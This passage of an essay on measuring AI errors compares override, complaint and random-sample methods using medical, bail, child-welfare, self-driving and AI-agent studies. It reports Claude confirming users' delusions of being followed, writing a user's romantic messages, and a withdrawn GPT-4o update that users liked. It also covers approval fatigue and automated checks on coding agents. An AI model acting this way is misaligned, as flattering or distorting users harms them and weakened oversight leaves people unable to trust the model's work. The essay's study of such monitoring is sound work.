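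In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors then reviewed patients' charts and judged whether the overrides were appropriate, using criteria based on guidelines and earlier research. They agreed with one another well (kappas of 0.79 to 0.97), much better than people who classified AI incidents did. But the share of overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

The clearest results come from a study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues. It covered 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at nearly the same rate, 77% and 78% according to Poly and colleagues, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides. Doctors therefore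 wrongly dismissed about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts.

The allergy alerts mostly interrupt doctors unnecessarily, so the hospital should revise them, as the OCC's reading of a high override rate would suggest. But the kidney alerts are mostly right, and removing them because doctors kept dismissing them would make patients less safe.

Some overriding looks like fatigue. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a separate study, covers 4,120 alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Prescribers who saw 20 or fewer alerts overrode 70% of them on average, while the 40 who saw more overrode 90.5%. In the study's chart review of 289 overrides, the heaviest overriders had a slightly smaller share of appropriate overrides than the rest. This counts against the possibility that doctors who see many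 alerts have sicker patients and better reasons to ignore the warnings.

An override counts as appropriate in these studies if it had an acceptable reason, which doesn't necessarily mean it did no harm. Only 5 of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five found more harmful drug effects after inappropriate overrides, which suggests that the reviewers' judgments are related to harm.

### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

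The result of releasing a defendant on bail can be measured by whether they turn up in court and stay out of trouble. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

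The researchers couldn't directly compare the judges' results with the algorithm's, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows whether detaining them was necessary. Depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. This range is too wide to be useful, as are the ranges for decisions that nobody appealed.

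Angelova and colleagues estimated how all defendants would behave if released by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. No judge released everyone, but some came close. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate (missed court dates and new arrests) against the share of defendants the judge released, and extended the line to 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have done at any release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges didn't look bad just for being lenient.

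On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar defendants, so a court administrator with only the override log could not have told them apart. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The bad judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address, and they became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offense while on release. Even with the full analysis and an average of about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues found most of the estimates for single judges too imprecise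 to grade individuals reliably.

Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Agreement isn't independent confirmation of a recommendation either, because the recommendation can influence the decision. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for the judge, presumably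 because a judge who followed the algorithm is harder to blame.

A tool can change drastically without much effect on the override rate. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised officers on whether to detain people and that stopped recommending release in June 2017. Recommendations to detain became much more common, but officers became only slightly more likely to override them. Their supervisors partly offset this increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release.

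### Call workers and a broken score

Human judgment looks better at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, they had a score from 1 to 20, based on public records, that estimated the risk to the children. If the estimated risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the county labeled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

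The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done in about 11,800 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers noticeably resisted the wrong scores. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Among cases that should have been mandatory, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw. They did not investigate 34% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 43% of those it had marked by mistake, even though each of these overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

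Results from the investigations support the same conclusion. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others. This is weaker evidence than a missed court date because the outcome is another employee's judgment, and nobody visited the families whose calls the workers had closed. Workers were also worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except at the very top of the scale.

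The bail and hotline studies conflict less than they seem, partly because they use different standards. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compared hotline workers' decisions with the score a working tool would have shown. A worker could do well on that comparison and still be a poorer judge of risk than the working tool. Angelova and colleagues compared bail judges with a working algorithm based on what defendants went on to do.

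The mistakes also differed in how easy they were to spot. Call workers could see that a score was wrong when it treated a family with a long history as having none, because they had both the file and the call. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, which De-Arteaga and colleagues think may have mattered. The bail judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. When a properly working algorithm got a defendant wrong, the judge would have found little in that report to reveal the error.

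An employee who checks the assistant's draft against the bank's fee schedule is in much the same position as the call workers, and will probably catch errors if given the time. Guessing whether a savings product will suit a customer in ten years is closer to the bail judges' task, so the bank shouldn't assume that overrides based on such guesses are improvements or reveal much about the assistant.

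### Test drivers who take the wheel

California's reports on self-driving test cars are a well-known case of people using overrides to rank companies. Under the state's testing rules, companies reported their test miles and disengagements every year. A disengagement was an occasion when the technology failed or the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Journalists could use these reports to calculate miles per disengagement and publish a league table.

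The number of miles per disengagement depended heavily on choices that each company made. Suppose two companies have identical cars and each company drives 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and reports the 100 occasions when a crash was at all possible. The other tells its drivers to wait until the last moment, and reports only the 10 clearest cases. The second company appears ten times as good, with 10,000 miles per disengagement against 1,000, although its testing is more dangerous. A company could also improve its figure by testing on empty suburban roads.

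Disengagements were still useful inside a company that kept its instructions and routes the same, because engineers could replay each one and look for the fault.

### Approving what a coding agent does

AI coding agents are now a large source of overrides. Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs code on a user's computer, originally asked for permission before each action by default. An Anthropic study published in early 2026 found that new users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. The share rose to more than 40% among users with over 750 sessions, according to a summary at jc-aiwiki. Interruptions, in which the user stops the agent partway through its work, also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

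Experienced users probably interrupt the agent more often because they have stopped checking each step in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong. They may also set it harder tasks. Taken alone, their higher interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that the agent serves them worse. The rise in automatic approval isn't a pure measure of trust either, because some users may just have got around to changing the default, as The Greek Courier's copy of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out.

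Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment on how attentive people are when they approve actions one at a time. The 1,053 paid testers worked in an artificial coding environment and didn't know what the test was about. Partway through, each saw one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If an agent proposed dangerous commands at a steady rate, refusals of those commands would therefore fall by about 70% over a long session, and the agent would appear from the log to be getting safer.

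Real users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission requests. In the earlier formula, with the testers' 13.6% as d, this rate means that 22% of the commands are dangerous if users never reject a safe one, which is hard to believe. If users reject 3% of safe commands, for instance because they had a different approach in mind, the same rate is possible with no dangerous commands at all. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the rejection rate about how often the agent tries something dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, which suggests that people look carefully when they have fewer and more interesting things to review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that comes with constant requests.

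Anthropic used the experiment to justify having an automated check handle most approvals. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers caught 6 that it had missed. The company had an interest in this result, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own code. The announcement gives no figure for how often the check blocks safe commands, the equivalent of f, and a check that blocked everything would block 100% of the dangerous ones. Still, these limitations can't easily explain a gap as large as 800 to 6.

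The automated check became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. Users on the default settings now see far fewer requests, so the number they reject will drop even if the agent behaves the same. A company that tracks rejections would need to start a new data series from that date.

### Twice the code and no more reversals

Software teams can also correct a change after accepting it, by reverting it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered them to double their output with AI. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged. After ten months, output per developer had nearly doubled, and AI wrote about 90% of the changes. The share of changes that developers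 later reverted stayed flat, as did fixes made after merging.

The flat revert rate could mean that quality held up or that errors rose while attention fell, because a change is reverted only when someone notices a problem. The number of changes per reviewer had also doubled, automated reviews had come to cover more changes than human ones, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

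Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes, 5% of them bad, and its staff later find and revert a fifth of the bad ones. That makes 100 reverts, or 1% of changes. Output then doubles to 20,000 changes, 10% of them bad, and the overworked staff find and revert only a tenth of the bad ones. The 200 reverts are still 1% of changes, but the number of bad changes left in the code has risen from 400 to 1,800.

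Nothing in the study shows that faults went unnoticed because scrutiny fell, and the flat rate of later fixes is some evidence against it, since many faults would probably have led to a repair, if not a full revert. The company was also unusually well placed to use AI, with no limits on spending for its coding tools. But the reassuring revert rate comes from the same months as the drop in scrutiny, so reverts alone can't show whether there were few faults or whether staff missed them.

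*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had written on all changes in early 2024. The figure for changes with no sign of AI was 46%, so reviewers were writing less, and perhaps paying less attention, on both kinds of change. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most changes made with AI help closed without any explicit review.

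Yet *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Both findings can be true, because an analysis of review conversations leaves out changes that nobody reviewed.

Studies like these also have to separate human reviews from automated ones. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated accounts made about 38% of the review entries, and review bots wrote about half of the comments. Counting all of them as human corrections would overstate how much reviewing people did.

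### What to write down

A log that holds only the number of overrides can't answer most of the questions these studies raise. For the draft with the wrong card fee, a usable entry might look like this:

| Record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Original output | "Card payments abroad are free" | Someone can check the error later and test the next model on it |
| Change | "Free" becomes "3%" | Separates corrections of fact from changes of tone |
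| Reason | Contradicts the fee schedule | Brings together errors with the same cause |
| Time spent | 50 seconds | Shows whether the employee could have read the draft |
| Later result | Fee schedule confirms 3% | Shows whether the employee was right |

What staff changed matters because they edit drafts for many reasons. If they edit 400 of 1,000 drafts and 380 of those edits only make the letter friendlier, an override rate of 40% would badly exaggerate the assistant's errors. Reasons are most useful if someone can check them, and an employee who picks "other" from a menu gives no information to check. Doctors who dismiss alerts often give the reason "will monitor", and a reviewer can look in the chart to see whether they did.

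The bank should also record how long employees take to accept a draft. Suppose the hurried team approved 600 of its 1,000 drafts within five seconds, too fast to read a letter. Only the other 400 could have been reviewed, so the team's 29 overrides amount to a rate of about 7% instead of 3%. Long times are less informative, because the employee may have been away from the desk.

The later result is the hardest part to collect, but it is easier for the bank than for the bail court. A court that detains a defendant can't observe what they would have done if released, whereas the card fee is 3% whichever answer the customer receives. For questions with a factual answer, the bank can check both the overrides and the drafts that staff accepted, even long afterwards. It should record the model version and whether a person or a program made the change.

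### Cases the assistant hands over

Escalations also need to be sorted by cause. An assistant may transfer a conversation to an employee because it can't answer, because a rule requires it, or because the customer insists. Companies often treat a low escalation rate as a success because each transfer costs money.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 conversations are too difficult for the assistant. It hands over 70% of those and 3% of the rest, which makes 970 escalations. The bank then adjusts it to make more attempts before handing over, and it hands over 40% of the difficult conversations and 1% of the others. Escalations fall by about half, to 490, but the number of difficult conversations that the assistant keeps, and probably gets wrong, doubles from 300 to 600. If the bank hides the button for reaching a person, the escalation rate will also fall, and some customers will leave.

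A useful entry would record the assistant's last answer, who asked for the transfer and why, how long the customer had been trying, and what the employee then told them. If the two answers match, the customer may only have wanted to hear it from a person. If they differ, the bank can check the employee's correction against the fee schedule and search its logs for other customers who got the assistant's answer and never asked for an employee.

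## Random checks of cases nobody reported

Michigan reviewed every one of its unappealed fraud findings to find out how many were wrong. A random sample can estimate that number with far less reading. If every case has the same chance of selection, errors appear in the sample about as often as they occur overall, whether or not anyone objected to them. Medical researchers have studied samples of patients' records since the 1980s, so hospitals offer some of the best evidence of what a reporting system misses.

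### Patient harm that staff didn't report

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) looked for harm by sampling patients rather than incident reports. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who had left a hospital in October 2008. A first round of reviewers picked out records with signs of trouble, such as a return to the hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read those records and identified 302 harms.

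The investigators asked the hospitals which of these events were in their incident reporting systems. The hospitals replied about 293 events and had reports of 40, a capture rate of 13.7% (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.4%). The rate depended heavily on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Found by physicians | Reported by staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 |
| Delirium or other mental change from medication | 29 | 7 |
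| Low blood sugar from medication | 17 | 2 |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 |

A hospital that multiplied all its reports by seven would get the total about right, but it would count 35 falls instead of 5 and would still count no cases of excess fluid.

Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after blood-thinning drugs. Hospital administrators thought that for 62% of all the harms, staff probably hadn't seen anything to report, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually report but didn't this time. If staff had reported all of those, they would still have reported only 38% of the harms, so reminding people to file reports would leave most harms unreported.

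The inspector general later repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. Of 266 events, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems and another 16% were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, so the hospitals captured between 35% and 51%. Hospitals may have improved, but the later study also counted other surveillance systems, so the two studies' rates aren't strictly comparable. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* again attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

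Even when a hospital captures an event, it may not report it to anyone outside. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had captured 94 of the events and were required to report 15 of those to outside authorities, but reported 5.

*‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) found a still wider gap. It compared three ways to find harm in the same 795 patient records from three large US hospitals with well-established safety programs. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4 harms, and an automated search of the codes that hospitals assign at discharge found 35. Trained reviewers found 354 by looking for "triggers", such as an abnormal test result or an antidote, and investigating each one.

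All the researchers had ties to the institute that developed this trigger method, and the institute paid for part of the study. But a separate team at one hospital checked the results against everything on file about the same patients. By that standard, the trigger method had identified 94.9% of the patients who suffered harm, and voluntary reports had identified none. The true number of harms is probably higher, because some never get into a patient's record. Kennerly, Kudyakov and da Graca (2014) used the same method at a large health system in Texas and found that voluntary reports and discharge codes together would have revealed less than 5% of the harms.

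These capture rates range from about 1% to perhaps 50%, so a bank has to measure its own assistant's rate instead of using one of them.

### A complaint file and 1,000 other conversations

Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 conversations. Customers complain about 120 of them, and staff confirm that the assistant was wrong in 60. The bank then draws a random 1,000 of the other 99,880 conversations, and reviewers find 12 errors. The estimated total is

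60 + 99,880 × (12 / 1,000) ≈ 1,260 errors

The 60 confirmed complaints are a little under 5% of that total, which is the capture rate. Before anyone read the sample, the bank knew only that there had been at least 60 errors.

The estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 errors. An error rate from about 0.6% to 2.1% could reasonably produce 12 errors in 1,000 conversations, so the total could be anywhere from about 680 to 2,140, and the capture rate from 2.8% to 8.8%. Unlike the uncertainty in a complaint count, this range shrinks as reviewers read more conversations. If they read 10,000 and found 120 errors, the capture rate would be between 4.0% and 5.7%. At five minutes per conversation, one person would take about two weeks to read 1,000 and about five months to read 10,000.

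Reviewers' mistakes also change the estimate. If they missed a fifth of the errors, the sample contained 15 rather than 12, and the estimated total rises to about 1,560. If they wrongly marked 5 correct answers as errors, only 7 of the 12 are real, and the total falls to about 760. A second person can quickly check the 12, but finding missed errors takes longer because someone has to reread conversations that the first reviewer passed.

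The bank also needs to draw the sample from its full log. If it samples only conversations that customers rated or that ended in a transfer to an employee, it will learn only about those customers. And it should wait for late complaints before calculating the capture rate.

### Estimating errors from two overlapping lists

A bank that can't take a random sample might instead compare two reporting channels using capture-recapture. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and then count the marked fish in a second catch.

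Suppose customers report 60 errors, branch staff report 50, and 10 errors are on both lists. Customers therefore found 10 of the staff's 50, or 20%. If the two channels are independent, customers should also have found about 20% of all errors, so the total is

60 × 50 / 10 = 300

The two lists contain 100 different errors, which leaves 200 that neither channel found. Because only 10 errors appear on both lists, the total could be from roughly 190 to 460, allowing for chance alone.

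The assumption that the two lists are independent is a much bigger worry. Suppose there are really 600 errors, 100 of them obvious and 500 subtle. Customers report half of the obvious errors and 2% of the subtle ones, which makes 60. Staff report 40% of the obvious errors and 2% of the subtle ones, which makes 50. The lists are as long as before, but they now share about 20 errors, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives 60 × 50 / 20 = 150, a quarter of the true number. Customers and staff notice the same obvious errors, so the large overlap makes it seem that they have found most of the errors.

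The estimate can also be too high. If employees correct a draft before the customer sees it, the customer has nothing to complain about, so the lists of overrides and complaints will hardly overlap even if there are few errors. The hospital comparison can't be used for an estimate either, because Classen and colleagues' three counts add up exactly to their total of 393, with no overlap shown.

A random sample avoids the problem because it is as likely to include a subtle error as an obvious one. The bank also doesn't need overlap, because it knows how many conversations it sampled from.

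### Searching for one harm in a thousand

Reading a random sample of conversations works well for errors that occur in 1% of them. If a harm occurs in 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 will contain one case on average, and more than a third of samples that size will contain none. AI companies therefore use classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories, to search many more conversations.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful. A classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

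| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

About 92% of the flagged conversations are harmless. A company that reported every flag as a harm would overstate the number of harms by a factor of 11, even though its classifier is correct about 99% of the time.

In principle, the formula for overrides can correct the total, with the classifier in place of the staff. The flag rate is 1.089%, so the harm rate is (1.089 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 0.1%. But if the false positive rate is 0.9% instead of 1%, the harm rate is 0.21%, more than twice as high. A test on 10,000 conversations known to be harmless would measure a 1% false positive rate only to within about 0.2 percentage points, so the harm rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.3%.

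It is better for people to read the flagged conversations, because all 1,089 together include 90 harmful ones, whereas a random sample of that size would contain about one. This does not show how many harmful conversations the classifier missed. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of the unflagged conversations and find none harmful, the bank can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 300 harmful ones remain, so the classifier might have found nearly all the harmful conversations or less than a quarter of them.

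### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, the figure Mengesha and colleagues used, and that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, although some people belong to more than one group.

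The percentages depend on whether users or messages are counted. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the share of users who showed them.

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that small differences in measurement greatly affect estimates of such rare events. It compared the difficulty to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The announcement doesn't include the detection system's false positive rate. Seven false positives per 10,000 users would be enough to produce the entire 0.07% estimate.

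These numbers also describe the users' condition, which ChatGPT may not have affected. Measuring harm requires knowing how often it responded badly. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced undesirable responses in real use by 65% to 80%, but it didn't publish the rate before or after. It published failure rates from tests, such as 9% for conversations about self-harm, but it had chosen those conversations because they were likely to go wrong. Mengesha and colleagues used test results of this kind to estimate the number of harmful chatbot conversations, so their estimates are probably too high.

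Even experts sometimes disagree on what counts as a bad response. When clinicians rated the same responses about mental health, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

### A week of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential". In one pattern, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were following them. In another, it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic interest.

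A small model first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as most coding help. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%).

With 1.5 million conversations, chance variation is small and puts the rate between about 0.072% and 0.080%. Classifier errors could change the rate far more. The researchers compared the classifier's ratings with one person's on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The two gave the same rating 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

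That is reasonable agreement for such a subjective task, but a difference of one level can greatly change the count of severe cases. According to Anthropic's summary, moderate reality distortion occurs in about 1 in 245 conversations, more than five times the severe rate. If the classifier rated a tenth of the truly moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up about half of the severe total. A check on 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. The first filter errs in the other direction, since it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the results as precise estimates.

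### Ratings that pointed the wrong way

The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Anthropic would therefore have found fewer of these cases by searching thumbs-down conversations than by randomly sampling the same number of rated ones. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had done well with users.

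Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for example after sending a message that Claude had written. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave above-average ratings. A person who believes that Claude has exposed a conspiracy has no reason to complain. Improving the complaint form would not reveal these cases, so somebody has to look at conversations that users were happy with.

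The comparison is limited because people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. A rating also covers the whole conversation, so a user might have liked the helpful parts and ignored the rest.

### Reading other people's conversations

Unlike customers who complain, those who never did may not expect anyone to read their conversations, which may include debts, an illness or a divorce. Sharma and colleagues handled this by having language models read the transcripts and summarize groups of similar conversations, and nobody looked at a user's data without permission.

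This protects users, but it makes the classifier harder to check. The 50 conversations that a person labeled came from users who had pressed a rating button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic study also limited its human checks to conversations that users had chosen to share. If the classifier performs worse on conversations that people keep private, neither check would show it.

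For privacy reasons, Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers had to use conversations that users had rated to study trends back to late 2024. Disempowerment potential rose over the following year, but they couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of users who leave ratings had changed.

A bank could ask a random group of customers for permission to read their conversations, but those who refuse may have had different experiences from those who agree. Suppose half agree, and the assistant makes errors in 1% of their conversations and 2% of everyone else's. The sample will show 1% when the true rate is 1.5%. The bank could instead remove names and account details before anyone reads the transcripts. That works for a question about card fees, which are the same for everyone, but a reviewer can't judge an answer about a pension without knowing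 which pension the customer has.

### Harm that happens after the chat

In the 2012 hospital study, about 5% of the harms became apparent only after the patient had gone home. The problem is larger for chatbots because users do almost everything with an answer outside the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. They regard both figures as minimums. Someone who loses a friend over a message Claude wrote for them may never tell Claude. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could miss regret expressed in a later one.

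Random checks help the bank more when the harm comes from a factual error. A reviewer can see today that the assistant misstated a pension rule, even if the customer won't lose money for twenty years. For card fees, the bank can also check its payment records to see whether the customer went on to use the card abroad, and so whether the wrong answer cost them €30 or nothing.

Transcripts are much less useful when the right answer depends on the customer's life. Suppose the assistant encourages someone to put their savings into a five-year account, and they lose their job three months later. The conversation may still look sensible. The bank could contact a random group of customers after six months and ask how things turned out, but if only a fifth reply, it again has to guess about the rest.

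### Whether a bank still needs complaints

If the bank learns more from a sample of 1,000 conversations than from all its complaints, it's reasonable to ask why it should keep counting complaints. They are expensive to handle, they come from an unrepresentative group of people, and most errors are never reported.

Small random samples are likely to miss rare failures. Suppose 10 out of a million conversations between a bank's AI and its customers lead to serious harm. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including even one of them. If each harmed customer has a 30% chance of complaining, the bank has a 97% chance of hearing from at least one.

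This argument depends on people noticing the harm, and the hospital evidence is discouraging. Staff reported every fall but only 2 of the 18 most serious events, and Classen and colleagues found no sign that voluntary reports detected severe harms better than mild ones. Reports are good for finding rare failures that are sudden and easy to trace to a cause. Neither complaints nor a small random sample will reliably find rare failures that look like ordinary bad luck, so the bank needs a classifier or some other targeted search for those.

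Complaints can also be better than random checks at detecting change. If the bank halves its assistant's errors, the next sample of 1,000 should contain about 6 errors instead of 12, a difference that chance could easily produce. Confirmed complaints should fall from 60 to 30, which is very unlikely to be chance. This comparison works only if the capture rate stays the same.

The hospital administrators interviewed by the inspector general's staff knew their reports were incomplete, and ten of the 34 said the data could be hard to interpret. The administrators kept using the reports mainly because staff who had been present could describe the patient, the circumstances and what might have gone wrong in more detail than other methods could. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events, and 5 led to changes in policy.

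The bank can also use a report to decide where to sample. If one customer complains about a wrong answer on early retirement, the bank can read 200 random conversations on that subject. If 20 of them contain the same mistake, it affects about 10% of all conversations on early retirement (95% confidence interval 6% to 15%), and the bank has good reason to search the rest.
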